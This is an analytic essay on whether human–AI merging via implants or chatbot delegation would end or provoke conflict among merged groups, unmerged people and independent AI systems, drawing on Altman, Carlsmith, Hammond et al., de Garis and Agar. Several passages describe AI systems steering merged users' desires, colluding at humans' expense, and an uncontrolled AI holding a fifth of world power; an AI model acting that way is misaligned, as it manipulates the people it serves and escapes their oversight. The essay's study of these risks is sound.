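# Conflict between merged humans, unmerged humans and differently aligned AI systems

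## What merging means and which groups could come into conflict

Merging with artificial intelligence (AI) would mean joining a person to an AI system so closely that the two think and act as one. *Self++* (2026), a paper on human–AI symbiosis, traces the idea to 1960, when J. C. R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which each partner's strengths would complement the other's. Two years later Douglas Engelbart proposed using technology to augment human intellect, and in 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that artifacts can become literal parts of a person's thinking. Much of this work concerns one person and one tool. If millions of people merge, some sooner than others and with different AI systems, there is also the political question of whether the merged groups, the people who have not merged and any AI systems outside human control would fight one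 another.

### Implants and delegation

Sam Altman's *The Merge* (2017), written while he was working on OpenAI, describes both senses of merging. People could connect physically, by plugging electrodes into their brains, or they could all become very close friends with a chatbot. OpenAI has since invested in Merge Labs, a young laboratory that works on brain–computer interfaces. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* says it did so because technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want.

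People could merge with AI by delegating decisions to a chatbot, which needs no special hardware. A person asks the chatbot what to write, then what to buy, then whom to trust, and eventually the chatbot is making the choices. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the close form of this arrangement "symbiotic agency", in which an AI agent works on a person's behalf and stays continuously coupled to that person. The person gives the agent a mandate and can revoke it. This power may help distinguish using a system from merging with it, because someone can formally hold the power but no longer be able to use it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the warning that people may come to depend on a system so critically that they cannot simply turn it off.

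A merged person, in the sense that matters for conflict, is anyone whose thinking and decisions depend so closely on an AI system that the two act as one agent. Merging does not require an implant, since someone with only a phone may have stopped making their own judgements altogether. An implant mainly changes how fast and how richly a person and a machine exchange information, and someone who uses one only to type still judges for themselves. A merged group consists of people who have merged with the same system, or with systems that share the same values, and who act together. Unmerged people use AI at most as a tool and keep their own judgement separate from it.

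This standard is stricter than the ones some writers use. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes human and AI as a "coupled epistemic unit" in which each side constrains the other, but the human still sets the goals and makes the moral judgements. Altman used a looser standard in 2017, when he thought the merge had already begun because phones were telling people what to do and search engines were deciding what they thought. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, treats writing as an early fusion of tool and toolmaker. If writing counts, nearly everyone merged long ago and the word no longer separates one group from another. The essay also calls the merge "a complex spectrum", which seems right, so any dividing line is partly a matter of convenience.

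There is little data on how far people have merged with AI so far. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, for signs that it could be disempowering its users. They found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, with much higher rates in personal matters such as relationships. In some cases the assistant wrote an entire personal message on a question of values and the user apparently sent it word for word. The rate rose over time, and users gave the more disempowering conversations better ratings. The share of users affected may differ from the share of conversations, because a single heavy user may account for many of them. The study also measured potential for disempowerment rather than actual loss of judgement. It supports the claim that deep delegation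 is rare, growing and pleasant, but it cannot be used to predict how many people will end up merged.

### Alignment is always to someone

Most technical definitions of AI alignment are narrower than the everyday use of "aligned", which often means safe. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) defines alignment as the problem of ensuring that a system behaves well in accordance with the values of another entity, which might be a person, an institution or all of humanity. A system that is aligned with one entity may therefore not be aligned with another.

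Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates this relation with Bob, an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bob builds Fred, a system with the same goal. Fred is fully aligned with Bob, but that does not make Fred safe for anyone else. Carlsmith also separates misalignment from incompetence. If a system tries to make money for its owner on the stock market and picks the wrong shares, it fails because of its beliefs, not its objectives. Misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour that arises from the objectives themselves, and it tends to look competent. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. He also notes that the designers' intentions might not be good.

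A system can therefore serve one group faithfully and still be a danger to another. One consequence is that a group keeps its old quarrels when it merges. Suppose two peoples dispute a river, and each merges with a system that faithfully pursues its interests. They still have the dispute, but both are now more capable, which might help them settle it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, points out that AI could search a larger space of compromises, monitor agreements or mediate. It also expects the selfish incentives behind a conflict to push each side to adopt AI for advantage, and warns that delegating to AI could make the fighting faster and larger in scale.

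The other consequence is that the group takes on its system's errors. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) reports a discussion of AI as a "System 0", a layer of outsourced memory and pattern recognition beneath a person's own fast and slow thinking. The participants worried that biases in that layer would pass into human judgement, and that people who rely on it would be exposed to manipulation through developers' design choices. A merged group is more exposed because its members all rely on the same system or similar ones, so they are likely to make the same mistake at the same time, and none of them has kept the separate judgement that might catch it. One way such errors could contribute to war is through flattery. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic answers reinforced users' misconceptions, and Sharma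 and colleagues found an assistant emphatically validating users' stories of persecution. A whole group's grievances could plausibly grow in the same way, but this is a guess.

Carlsmith writes that he would feel substantially better about the future if people could reliably align one system with one designer or set of designers, and he disagrees with Critch's view that research should focus on many people delegating to many systems. Hammond and colleagues argue that capable and aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disastrous outcomes together. These positions differ less than they seem to, because reliable alignment would remove much of the danger from AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them but would not resolve a conflict between two human groups.

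### What counts as conflict

Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" more broadly than most people do. They apply it to any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier. A setting is mixed-motive when the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. An outcome is off the Pareto frontier when some available alternative would make at least one party better off and none worse off.

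If two groups must divide an energy supply worth 100, a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split are both on the frontier. If they fight, destroy a fifth of the supply and end with 50 and 30, the outcome is off the frontier, because a 60–40 split would have left both better off. War is the extreme case, while milder ones include an arms race that leaves the sides' relative strength unchanged and a fishery that both sides empty. In GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) that the survey describes, AI models shared fishing grounds, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models prevented collapse of the resource only 54% of the time. Those models are now old, but the test shows how parties can seriously harm each other without fighting.

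If one group surrenders everything without a fight, the outcome may well be on the frontier, in which case this definition doesn't count it as conflict. Showing that merging will bring peace therefore doesn't show that the peace would be just or worth wanting. Groups miss bargains that would leave all of them better off largely because they keep secrets from each other and make promises that nobody can enforce.

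Conflict is one of the survey's three kinds of failure. Another is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on different rules of the road, so that one moved right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and the other moved left, following what they describe as the Indian convention. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Forty simulations is a small sample, but the result matters for merged groups because both models had the same goal of letting the ambulance through and differed only in the rules they were trained on.

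Collusion is cooperation that others have reason to fear. For example, the AI systems of two rival groups might reach an agreement with each other at the expense of the people in both groups.

The survey also names seven conditions that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, trouble with commitment and trust, emergent agency (a collection of systems acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has) and weak multi-agent security. Most of these conditions would exist between merged groups. Information asymmetries and the lack of trustworthy commitments matter most for war.

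### One power or several

These conflicts would not arise if everyone merged with one system at once. Critch and Krueger give reasons to expect otherwise in their multiplicity thesis. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful AI system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and other laboratories will try to build similar systems. This argument depends on incentives, and it could fail if one party moved fast enough to shut the others out.

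Critch and Krueger also imagine that half of humanity suddenly becomes able to think a thousand times faster. They say science and diplomacy might advance rapidly, or the upheaval might trigger attempts to seize power by force. This scenario illustrates uneven merging fairly well, except that the faster half is not divided into rival factions.

A world in which several actors hold decisive power is multipolar, and a world in which only one does is unipolar. Which label applies depends on how strictly one defines "decisive". Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, counts a single actor as dominant only if it can act with confident impunity even when the rest of the world unites against it. By that test, the world has always been multipolar, even in the years after the Cold War when the United States had no equal. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine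 intelligence*, also sets a strict standard. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as having an effective answer to every possible move by one's opponents, so even a long lead is not enough by itself. He reserves philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" for an AI system that gains such an advantage.

### Four actors

A simple example with four actors helps keep the arguments comparable. Each actor has a share of the world's total power, counting wealth, computing capacity and weapons together.

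| Actor | Who decides | Share of power |
|---|---|---|
| Group North | People merged with one AI system | 40 |
| Group South | People merged with another AI system, which has different values | 30 |
| The unmerged group | People who use AI as a tool at most | 10 |
| The independent AI system | The system itself, which answers to no human group | 20 |

The numbers are invented. Assuming that power adds up when actors join forces, the world in this example is multipolar, because the other three together hold 60 against North's 40.

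These four actors could fight first over energy and computing power, since all of them need both and what one uses the others cannot. Takahashi expects autonomous systems in general to seek resources that improve their ability to predict, including computing capacity, and calculates that performance far beyond the human level would take a great deal of energy on conventional computers. Control of the next generation of AI systems may matter more in the long run, because whoever trains those systems chooses their values, and a group that loses control may not get another chance to gain it.

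Another kind of dispute concerns the legal status of merged people. If a system plans a crime and the person merged with it carries it out, a court has to decide whether there are one or two offenders. The essay in Hyperdimensional asks what a subpoena or search warrant would mean once devices hold data about what goes on in someone's mind. South might recognise merged people as full citizens while the unmerged group regards them as mouthpieces for a machine.

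The last issue is the right to stay unmerged. The same essay expresses hope that people will be able to opt out for religious, medical or family reasons, but also doubt that markets would allow it. Those who merge are likely to outcompete those who do not, "perhaps comically so", and the essay concludes that governments would have to protect the people who refuse. In the example, the unmerged group holds a tenth of the power, so its protection depends on what the other groups want.

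No population has merged with an AI system in the full sense, and no AI system holds a fifth of the world's power. The evidence on how these four groups would act toward one another is therefore indirect. It comes from mathematical models of bargaining, the history of rival human blocs, and experiments with present AI systems in settings much simpler than the one in the table.

People disagree about where merging would lead. Some, including Altman, think it would remove the conflict because humans and AI would become one team whose members care about each other. Others expect it to divide humanity into camps with incompatible values and end in war. Some think several rival groups would be safer than one because each could keep the others in check. Others believe no such balance can last and the rivalry will end with a single power ruling everyone.

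## The view that merging removes the conflict

Altman argued in 2017 that humans and superhuman AI would be two species competing for dominance, and that they "are going to have conflict" because only one can be dominant. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", since everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he thought, humanity might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He didn't think people could avoid the choice by halting the technology, because he expected somebody to build superhuman AI unless humanity destroyed itself first. He still presents AI as something that should strengthen people. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes a May 2026 post in which he wrote that OpenAI wants to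 build tools to "augment and elevate people".

In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball expects each person to command the equivalent of a company of a thousand AI employees, and he doubts that people could stay in control of such a world without help. He writes that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way" to keep pace. He also objects to the alternative of strict limits on AI, because they would commit governments to using violence anywhere in the world to police software that costs nothing to copy. Merging might also make the AI more capable. Much human skill is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to write it down, and a system with access to brain activity might learn some of it. The AI would then have a reason to keep the human it had merged with, at least until it had learned what the human knows.

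Ray Kurzweil, the AI scientist known for predicting that technology will let people exceed the limits of their biological brains, cares more about growth than safety. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports him saying in September 2026 that phones slow down people's access to AI and that the aim is to merge the phone with the brain. "The whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers," he said. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, talks mostly about speed. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he hoped that implants might carry a megabit per second within five years, faster than anyone can type or speak. These remarks help explain why people would want to merge, but of the four cases for merging, only Altman's is based on preventing a fight.

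### The steps of the argument

Altman's essay is short and leaves several steps out. Written in full, with the missing steps marked, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody will build superhuman AI, and nobody can prevent it.
2. Humans and AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one can be.
3. Two parties that want something only one can have will come into conflict.
4. Merging turns humans and AI into a single party.
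5. (Unstated) Nearly everyone merges.
6. (Unstated) They do it at about the same time.
7. (Unstated) The systems they merge with share the same values.
8. (Unstated) The human part of each merged person keeps a say in what that person does.

If all eight conditions hold, there are no opposing sides left to fight. If many people stay out, they remain a second party. If some people merge years before others, the early group may have settled who rules before the rest merge. Merged groups whose AI systems have different values still want different things. If the human part loses its say in decisions, the conflict ends because the AI has won, which is the outcome Altman wanted to avoid.

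Step 4 is also weaker than it looks. Humans are already one species, and they still fight wars with each other. Peace on Altman's team would depend on its members caring about everyone's well-being, and he gives no reason to think that merging with machines would make them care. The right AI partner might make people kinder or better at seeing the other side, but that would depend on how the partner was built.

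Altman concedes that merging needs worldwide coordination, which is slow. This is in tension with his view that nobody can stop AI, because a world able to agree on how to merge might also be able to agree on what not to build. He could fairly reply that countries and companies would more readily agree to merging, which gives each of them an advantage, than to a ban, which makes them give one up. But this reply covers only merging in general. For everyone to merge with the same system, or with systems that share values, all but one of the developers would have to give up their own design, and that is about as hard to agree on as a ban.

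### What the technology can do in late 2026

Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a dossier drawn from the company's announcements, 21 people had the device two years later. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports more than 30 by 25 November 2026. The company announced that day that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed a more advanced trial in people with ALS, a disease that damages the nerve cells controlling movement. No regulator has approved a Neuralink device for general use.

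A robot inserts flexible electrodes into the brain, and software turns movement-related activity into commands for a computer. Participants move a cursor and type, and one has fed himself with a robotic arm. Several have matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person achieves with a mouse, and one passed 10 in his first week. This rate measures how much information a user's choices convey. Someone who correctly picks one of 1,024 equally likely targets every second transmits 10 bits per second, because 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to imagined fingers.

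All these figures come from Neuralink. For comparison, Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant with a spinal cord injury who used a different implant to type 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. In a trial by Paradromics, another maker of implants, a 68-year-old woman whose disease had made her speech very hard to understand spoke through a computer. News India Times' *She lost her voice* explains that the software identifies the sounds she is trying to make and assembles them into words and then sentences.

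These medical achievements restore abilities that most people already have. A healthy person can reach 10 bits per second with a computer mouse. None of the results shows that an implant makes anyone think faster or better than an unaided person, which is what keeping up with AI would require.

Musk's megabit would be about 100,000 times the present rate. Paradromics cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that human behaviour as a whole produces only around 10 bits of information per second. If they are right, the person is the bottleneck, and a faster connection would mostly carry signals that the person never chose to send. Those signals might still be useful to an AI partner, but they would not help the person express their will more quickly.

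Far fewer people have received implants than was forecast, too. On the last day of 2025 Musk promised "high-volume production" of implants in 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*, but eleven months later Neuralink had added perhaps a dozen participants. The hardware has become more dependable. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported in 2024 that only 10–15% of the electrodes worked in the first patient, and Neuralink reports a better signal in 18 of the next 20 people. But Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) counts only about a hundred people worldwide, or roughly one in 80 million, who have received an implanted interface from any company in clinical trials.

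Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that some in the field think healthy people will never choose a brain interface that requires cutting deep into their heads. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, is looking for a way to avoid such surgery. It says it plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", and it also relies on ultrasound. Before the company existed, some of its founders had used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in patients with brain injuries. Infobae notes that Merge Labs has not said what products it intends to offer.

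Merge Labs raised $252 million in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*, from UNIAN, attributes $250 million to OpenAI alone, which would leave almost nothing for the other investors. OpenAI says it took part in the round but doesn't name a sum, and says Altman is a co-founder of Merge Labs "in a personal capacity". UNIAN most likely mistook the whole round for OpenAI's share.

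Subsense, the company Kurzweil now advises, is at an earlier stage. It wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles that would travel to the brain. A cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic reports that Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice, and that the cap it displayed was a non-working mock-up.

The claims about enhancement are still forecasts, and people who merge through hardware will probably do so at different times over many years. Delegating to a chatbot could spread much faster, so it offers a better chance of everyone merging at about the same time, but the chatbots come from rival companies.

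### Several teams instead of one

Suppose people merge with *k* AI systems whose values differ, *m* other systems stay independent, and some people never merge. The world then contains *k* + *m* + 1 actors. In the example with North and South, *k* is 2 and *m* is 1, which gives the four actors. Altman's single team exists only if *k* is 1, *m* is 0 and everyone merges.

If no one had merged, the same three AI systems and a united humanity would also have made four parties, so merging has changed who the parties are but not how many there are. It could still help, because two of the three AI systems now include people in their decisions. If those people keep their influence, neither system has much reason to eliminate humanity as a whole. This claim is more modest than Altman's and easier to defend.

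Commercial rivalry makes a *k* of 1 unlikely. OpenAI plans to work with Merge Labs on AI models for its interfaces, so a Merge device may well work best with OpenAI's systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* notes that the investment puts OpenAI in direct competition with Neuralink. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We’re Not Ready For* (2026) also describes a split in outlook, in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favour a world of empowered individuals, while a camp led by Anthropic thinks centralisation is needed to keep authoritarian rulers from gaining the upper hand. This is one commentator's sketch, and companies do not simply copy their founders' politics into their products. But if developers disagree about who should hold power, their systems could differ on it too, which would give merged groups a great deal to fight over.

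Ball regards merging as a personal decision and would welcome more than one kind of merge, hoping for "a great diversity of outcomes". He and Altman often agree in this debate, but Ball wants to protect people's liberty to join a different team. If people had that liberty, the world could still be peaceful, but groups would have to bargain with each other to keep the peace.

The same commentary likens Altman's one team to the Borg, the fictional collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs every species it meets. The comparison is unfair to Altman, because a team has separate members, which the Borg largely lacks. But it does point to a drawback of reducing *k* to 1. If everyone has merged with one system, people who come to dislike its values have no other system to join.

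Torres doubts that most people would get the chance to merge, and argues that billionaires would keep the technology for themselves. The argument relies on the habits of the very rich, such as their bunkers and gated communities, and mainly concerns uploading minds to computers. Cheap chatbots are evidence against this prediction. Even so, a gap between merged and unmerged people could open without anyone planning it. When Lex Fridman suggested that faster implants would allow new ways of interacting with computers, Musk added that they would do the same between people, provided the other person wanted a Neuralink too. People with implants would then talk most easily to each other. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis expects those who stay unmerged to count the merged among their enemies.

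### Who decides inside a merged person

The premise that the human part still influences decisions is the hardest to check from outside. A merged person whose AI partner makes all the decisions would look much like one who is still in charge, and might not feel any different.

Steering could begin when software interprets brain signals, which are noisy, so the software has to guess what the person probably meant. Speech implants already do this, and a patient who is trying to say a particular sentence can tell when the computer gets it wrong. Mistakes are harder to catch when the person had no definite sentence in mind. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI to work on Conduit, a company training AI to turn brain readings taken from outside the skull into text. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (2026), she imagines a morning in 2027 when she glances at a chart, feels vaguely confused,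 and a model converts the confusion into an instruction to relabel the chart. Later, while she makes coffee, a passing thought about a lunch appointment leads an AI agent to decide that another chart needs updating.

Bashkansky offers this as an optimistic picture, in which AI becomes "a natural, joyful extension of you". In the coffee scene, the agent infers a wish and acts on it without being asked. When she sees the result, she may well agree that it was what she wanted. If she always agrees, it is hard to tell whether the system is following her wishes or creating them. Ball hopes for a system that could express a user's desires better than the user can. Such a system could also present its own preference, or its developer's, as the user's desire, and the user would find it hard to object.

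Devices that write to the brain as well as read from it could go further and alter what a person wants. Subsense wants to stimulate neurons, and Ball describes neurofeedback products that might one day make a person aware of connections between their own ideas. The implants described above mainly read, so the danger is still in the future. But software can already steer people without an implant. Altman wrote in 2017 that he had "a very hard time" resisting what online algorithms steered him to do and that he had become addicted to the internet. Those algorithms did what their creators told them to do, by methods that he thought no human could work out. His experience is evidence that the AI side of a merge can prevail over the human side.

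Steering is avoidable. A developer could build a system that must be as loyal to its user as a lawyer is to a client and must ask the user before acting on a guess. The developer could also let outsiders inspect how the system interprets signals. Rules for neurotechnology could require these protections. Altman's argument holds only if they work for nearly everyone, because a developer that can steer millions of merged people could use them in a conflict while they believe they are acting freely.

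### Shared dependence

Someone who accepts that there will be several teams can still defend merging. If North and South both depend on the same AI system to think and work, each would harm itself by attacking the other, even if they don't share values. Bashkansky predicts that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to work directly with Conduit's encoded thoughts. If so, people merged with different AI systems might still rely on one maker's interface.

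Whether shared dependence would restrain anyone depends on what war does to the shared system. Suppose North is certain to defeat South and take an energy supply worth 20, and that the system is worth 30 to each group. If the fighting destroys the system, North gains 20 and loses 30, so it does better by staying at peace. If North can capture the system intact, it gains 20, loses nothing, and can cut South off afterwards. Shared dependence then makes war more tempting, because North can win control of the system as well as the energy supply. The reply holds only if the system is impossible to seize and easy to ruin, or so widely distributed that no group could run it alone.

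Neither side can have a good substitute for the shared system, either. If North keeps a backup that would provide 25 of the 30, it would lose only 5 without the shared system and would again gain from war. The system's operator must also treat both groups alike, since an operator that favours North could cut South off without a fight. The condition about substitutes looks the least stable, because a group that fears being cut off has good reason to build a replacement, and once it has one, the prospect of losing the shared system no longer deters it from war.

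## The view that merging divides humanity and leads to war

In *The Artilect War* (2008), de Garis predicts that merging would hasten a war among humans that would kill billions of people late this century. Altman, by contrast, hopes that merging would prevent a war between humans and machines. De Garis's paper condenses his 2005 book of the same title. At the time, he directed a Chinese project to build an artificial brain.

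De Garis uses "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean a machine with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human. He gets this figure by comparing how many bits a brain and a machine could process per second. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection carries at most about 10 bits per second, which makes 10¹⁶ bits per second. A handheld device that stored one bit on every atom and switched it in a quadrillionth of a second could process 10⁴⁰ bits per second. De Garis expected storage that dense by about 2020, but nobody has come close to selling such a device. His argument about war requires only machines that many people believe could replace them, so it doesn't depend on this figure.

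### Three camps and a first strike

De Garis expects the question of whether to build artilects to divide the world as bitterly as the question of who should own capital once did. The people he calls Cosmists want to build them. They see human concerns as trivial beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and building a higher form of being as almost a religious duty. He argues that money and military rivalry also favour the Cosmists, because artificial brains will become the world's largest industry and neither the United States nor China can risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers.

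Terrans oppose artilects because such machines might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis means hardware components, but his Cyborgs are otherwise close to merged people. In the example with four actors, North and South would be Cyborgs and the independent AI system would be an artilect. The unmerged group would contain both Terrans and Cosmists, since a person can favour building superhuman machines without merging with one.

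In de Garis's scenario, the path to war starts with household robots that get smarter every year. Alarm spreads from engineers to the public, and political parties form around the three positions. Extremists assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn down robot factories. The Terrans conclude that they must act before artilects and advanced Cyborgs exist, because ordinary humans would lose any fight against them. They plan to seize the world government, which de Garis expects to exist by mid-century, and kill millions of Cosmists and Cyborgs. But the Cosmists have followed the Terrans' arguments and built up their own weapons, so they hit back at once.

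This is a preventive war, begun by a side that expects to be weaker later. The Terrans justify it by weighing a few million deaths against the survival of billions. If a first strike would kill 5 million people out of 8 billion, it would save lives on average as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,600. Even a Terran who thought extinction unlikely could therefore persuade himself that a strike was justified.

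If the Cosmists are armed and the war kills 3 billion people, the same reasoning justifies a strike only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 37.5 percentage points. Terrans who knew about the Cosmists' weapons would need to be far more certain of disaster before they attacked. De Garis treats the preparations only as a reason why the war would be so deadly, and doesn't consider that they might deter it. He could reply that frightened people don't make such calculations, or that the Terrans might count on surprise.

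### Why the Cyborgs bring the strike closer

Some of de Garis's Cyborgs make an argument similar to Altman's: if all humans became artilects, Cosmists and Terrans would have nothing to fight about. De Garis thinks the Terrans would never accept this, because they would see hardly any difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, and would regard each person who merged as another enemy. In an interview with Vice, he imagined adding a grain of sand to a newborn baby's brain, in which every atom of the grain worked as computer memory. The grain would have far more computing ability than the brain, and in his view the baby would be "no longer human".

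De Garis adds that the growing presence of Cyborgs in daily life would alarm the Terrans and bring their first strike closer. This is plausible, since a merged colleague is harder to ignore than an AI system in a distant data centre. He also expects parents to be horrified at the thought of their children becoming alien to them. But a parent whose child has merged might side with the child, and a movement that proposes to kill its members' families would have trouble recruiting. Merging by delegation would also be much harder to see than he assumes.

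In the same interview, de Garis rejected the *Terminator* plot, in which humanity fights the machines, because he thinks people would become alarmed before the machines got very smart. He is torn about the right choice himself. He said it would be tragic for humanity to freeze its development at its present puny level, but he also feared that artilects could kill everyone as carelessly as a person crossing a carpet kills bacteria.

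### War deaths and audience votes

One of De Garis's two pieces of evidence is a curve of deaths in major wars, with 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. He extends the curve to the late twenty-first century and gets billions. The arithmetic is roughly right if deaths grow exponentially. If they kept growing at the rate between the Napoleonic Wars and the Second World War, a major war in 2090 would kill about 4 billion people using the low estimate for the Second World War and about 17 billion using the high one. The higher figure is about twice the number of people now alive.

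Three wars are too few to establish a trend, and the choice of wars matters. The Taiping Rebellion in China killed perhaps 20 million people in the middle of the nineteenth century, and including it would remove most of the rise before 1914. No war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. The curve also shows total deaths, not the share of the population killed, so part of its rise reflects population growth. Even a reliable curve could not show that Terrans will fight Cosmists. De Garis describes billions of deaths as typical of any major war in that period, whatever its cause. At most, then, he has a reason to think that a war over merging would be terrible if it happened, and the existence of nuclear weapons is already a better reason to think so.

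De Garis also cites votes from his own lectures, which he usually ended by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might decide to wipe it out. Audiences split about 50–50, and sometimes 60–40 one way or the other. He thinks such an even split would make the conflict more bitter.

The votes suggest that people who have heard the case for and against artilects can disagree about them, and that both answers can attract many supporters. They are weak evidence about the wider public, since the voters had chosen to attend a talk on the subject and had just listened to de Garis. They also don't show that anyone would be willing to kill over the question. De Garis noticed that most people were "highly ambivalent", as he was, and an ambivalent audience would split about evenly without containing two hostile camps. Such people might change their minds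 or settle for a compromise. Because voters could only answer yes or no, the votes also don't show how many would have preferred to become Cyborgs.

### The same fear about genes

Bioethicists made a similar prediction about genetic engineering. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) called for an international treaty against cloning people and making genetic changes that children would inherit. They feared that a "posthuman" species would see ordinary humans as inferior and fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might foresee this and kill the posthumans before either side had done any harm. They concluded that species-altering experiments were potential weapons of mass destruction.

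Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, replies that some group may always decide that another is fit for slavery or slaughter, and that societies have laws and institutions to prevent it. These don't require everyone to be equally able. Peaceful countries already contain people of very different strength and intelligence, and Bostrom sees no reason why adding enhanced people should tear those countries apart. He also doubts there would be two species, and expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with people who have none. He points out that the tallest 90% of the population don't gang up to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, though in principle they could.

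The height example works because tall people have no common cause and no easy way to organise, and because the police and army would stop them if they tried. A merged group might have both a common cause and a way to organise, since its members share a system that could coordinate them. Law protects the weak when the institutions that enforce it are stronger than any group likely to break it. Bostrom's reply is convincing for one country with a few thousand merged people, but much less so for the four-actor example, where no police force has authority over North and South and the unmerged group has a tenth of the power. In de Garis's story, the Terrans begin their purge by taking over the government, then use the institutions that ought to protect the minority to kill it.

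Bostrom concedes part of this view. He treats separately the case of an enhanced being, or a small group of them, powerful enough to take over the planet. In 2005, he thought superintelligent machines might raise this concern within a few decades. He says anyone who wants to create such a being is obliged to ensure that it is humane. This relies entirely on the creator's competence and good faith, and unmerged humans may doubt both.

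The treaty that Annas and colleagues proposed was never adopted. France and Germany began a narrower effort at the United Nations to ban human cloning, but after two years of debate countries voted 80 to 79 to suspend the talks, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). In February 2005 a UN committee backed a non-binding declaration. McCook, in *UN bans reproductive cloning*, reported that one diplomat described its wording as intentionally ambiguous. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, nonetheless writes that bans on editing heritable genes are in force worldwide. If so, governments have largely achieved what Annas and colleagues wanted without the treaty. Clinics can edit such genes only in a very early embryo during fertility treatment, so inspectors would know where to look. Brain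 surgery offers a similar checkpoint for implants, but delegation to a chatbot does not.

### Whether the enhanced would treat others as equals

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher in New Zealand, doubts that ordinary people would stay equal even if enhanced people behaved well. His book *Humanity's End* compares the ability gap between posthumans and humans to that between humans and chimpanzees, according to Bronstein (2010, *Book review*). With a gap that large, humans could offer posthumans little in return for decent treatment, and posthumans might treat them merely as a means. Against those who hope that humans, posthumans and apes will recognise each other as persons with common rights, Agar argues that people today deny apes political protection, and that even animal-rights activists put humans first in an emergency.

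Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, argues that genetic or "cybernetic" enhancement could create post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than any human has now. A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right, which determines what others may do to it. Most people already accept that rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Agar thinks it unlikely that human status is the highest possible, because the ability to reason about how to act can improve without limit. Humans could not describe the higher status themselves, because anyone who really understood it would already have it, so they would have to take the post-persons' word for it.

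The danger for ordinary people lies in what Agar calls "supreme opportunities", which are chances to gain a benefit rather than respond to an emergency. Many people accept that in an extreme emergency it can be right to sacrifice a few to save very many. Nobody accepts lethal experiments on one person to find a cure for others, but humans do perform them on monkeys to find cures for humans. Agar suspects that people escape this treatment only because no one involved ranks above them. Post-persons might be entitled to experiment on ordinary humans, whose bodies would be a useful model of their own. Such sacrifices could become common, because these opportunities come far more often than emergencies.

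Agar assumes for the sake of argument that post-persons always act rightly and take over without disorder, so he doesn't predict a war. But people who learned that they could now be subjected to lethal experiments would have good reason to fight, whether or not the experiments could be justified. His argument therefore supplies a motive for the first strike that Annas and colleagues feared.

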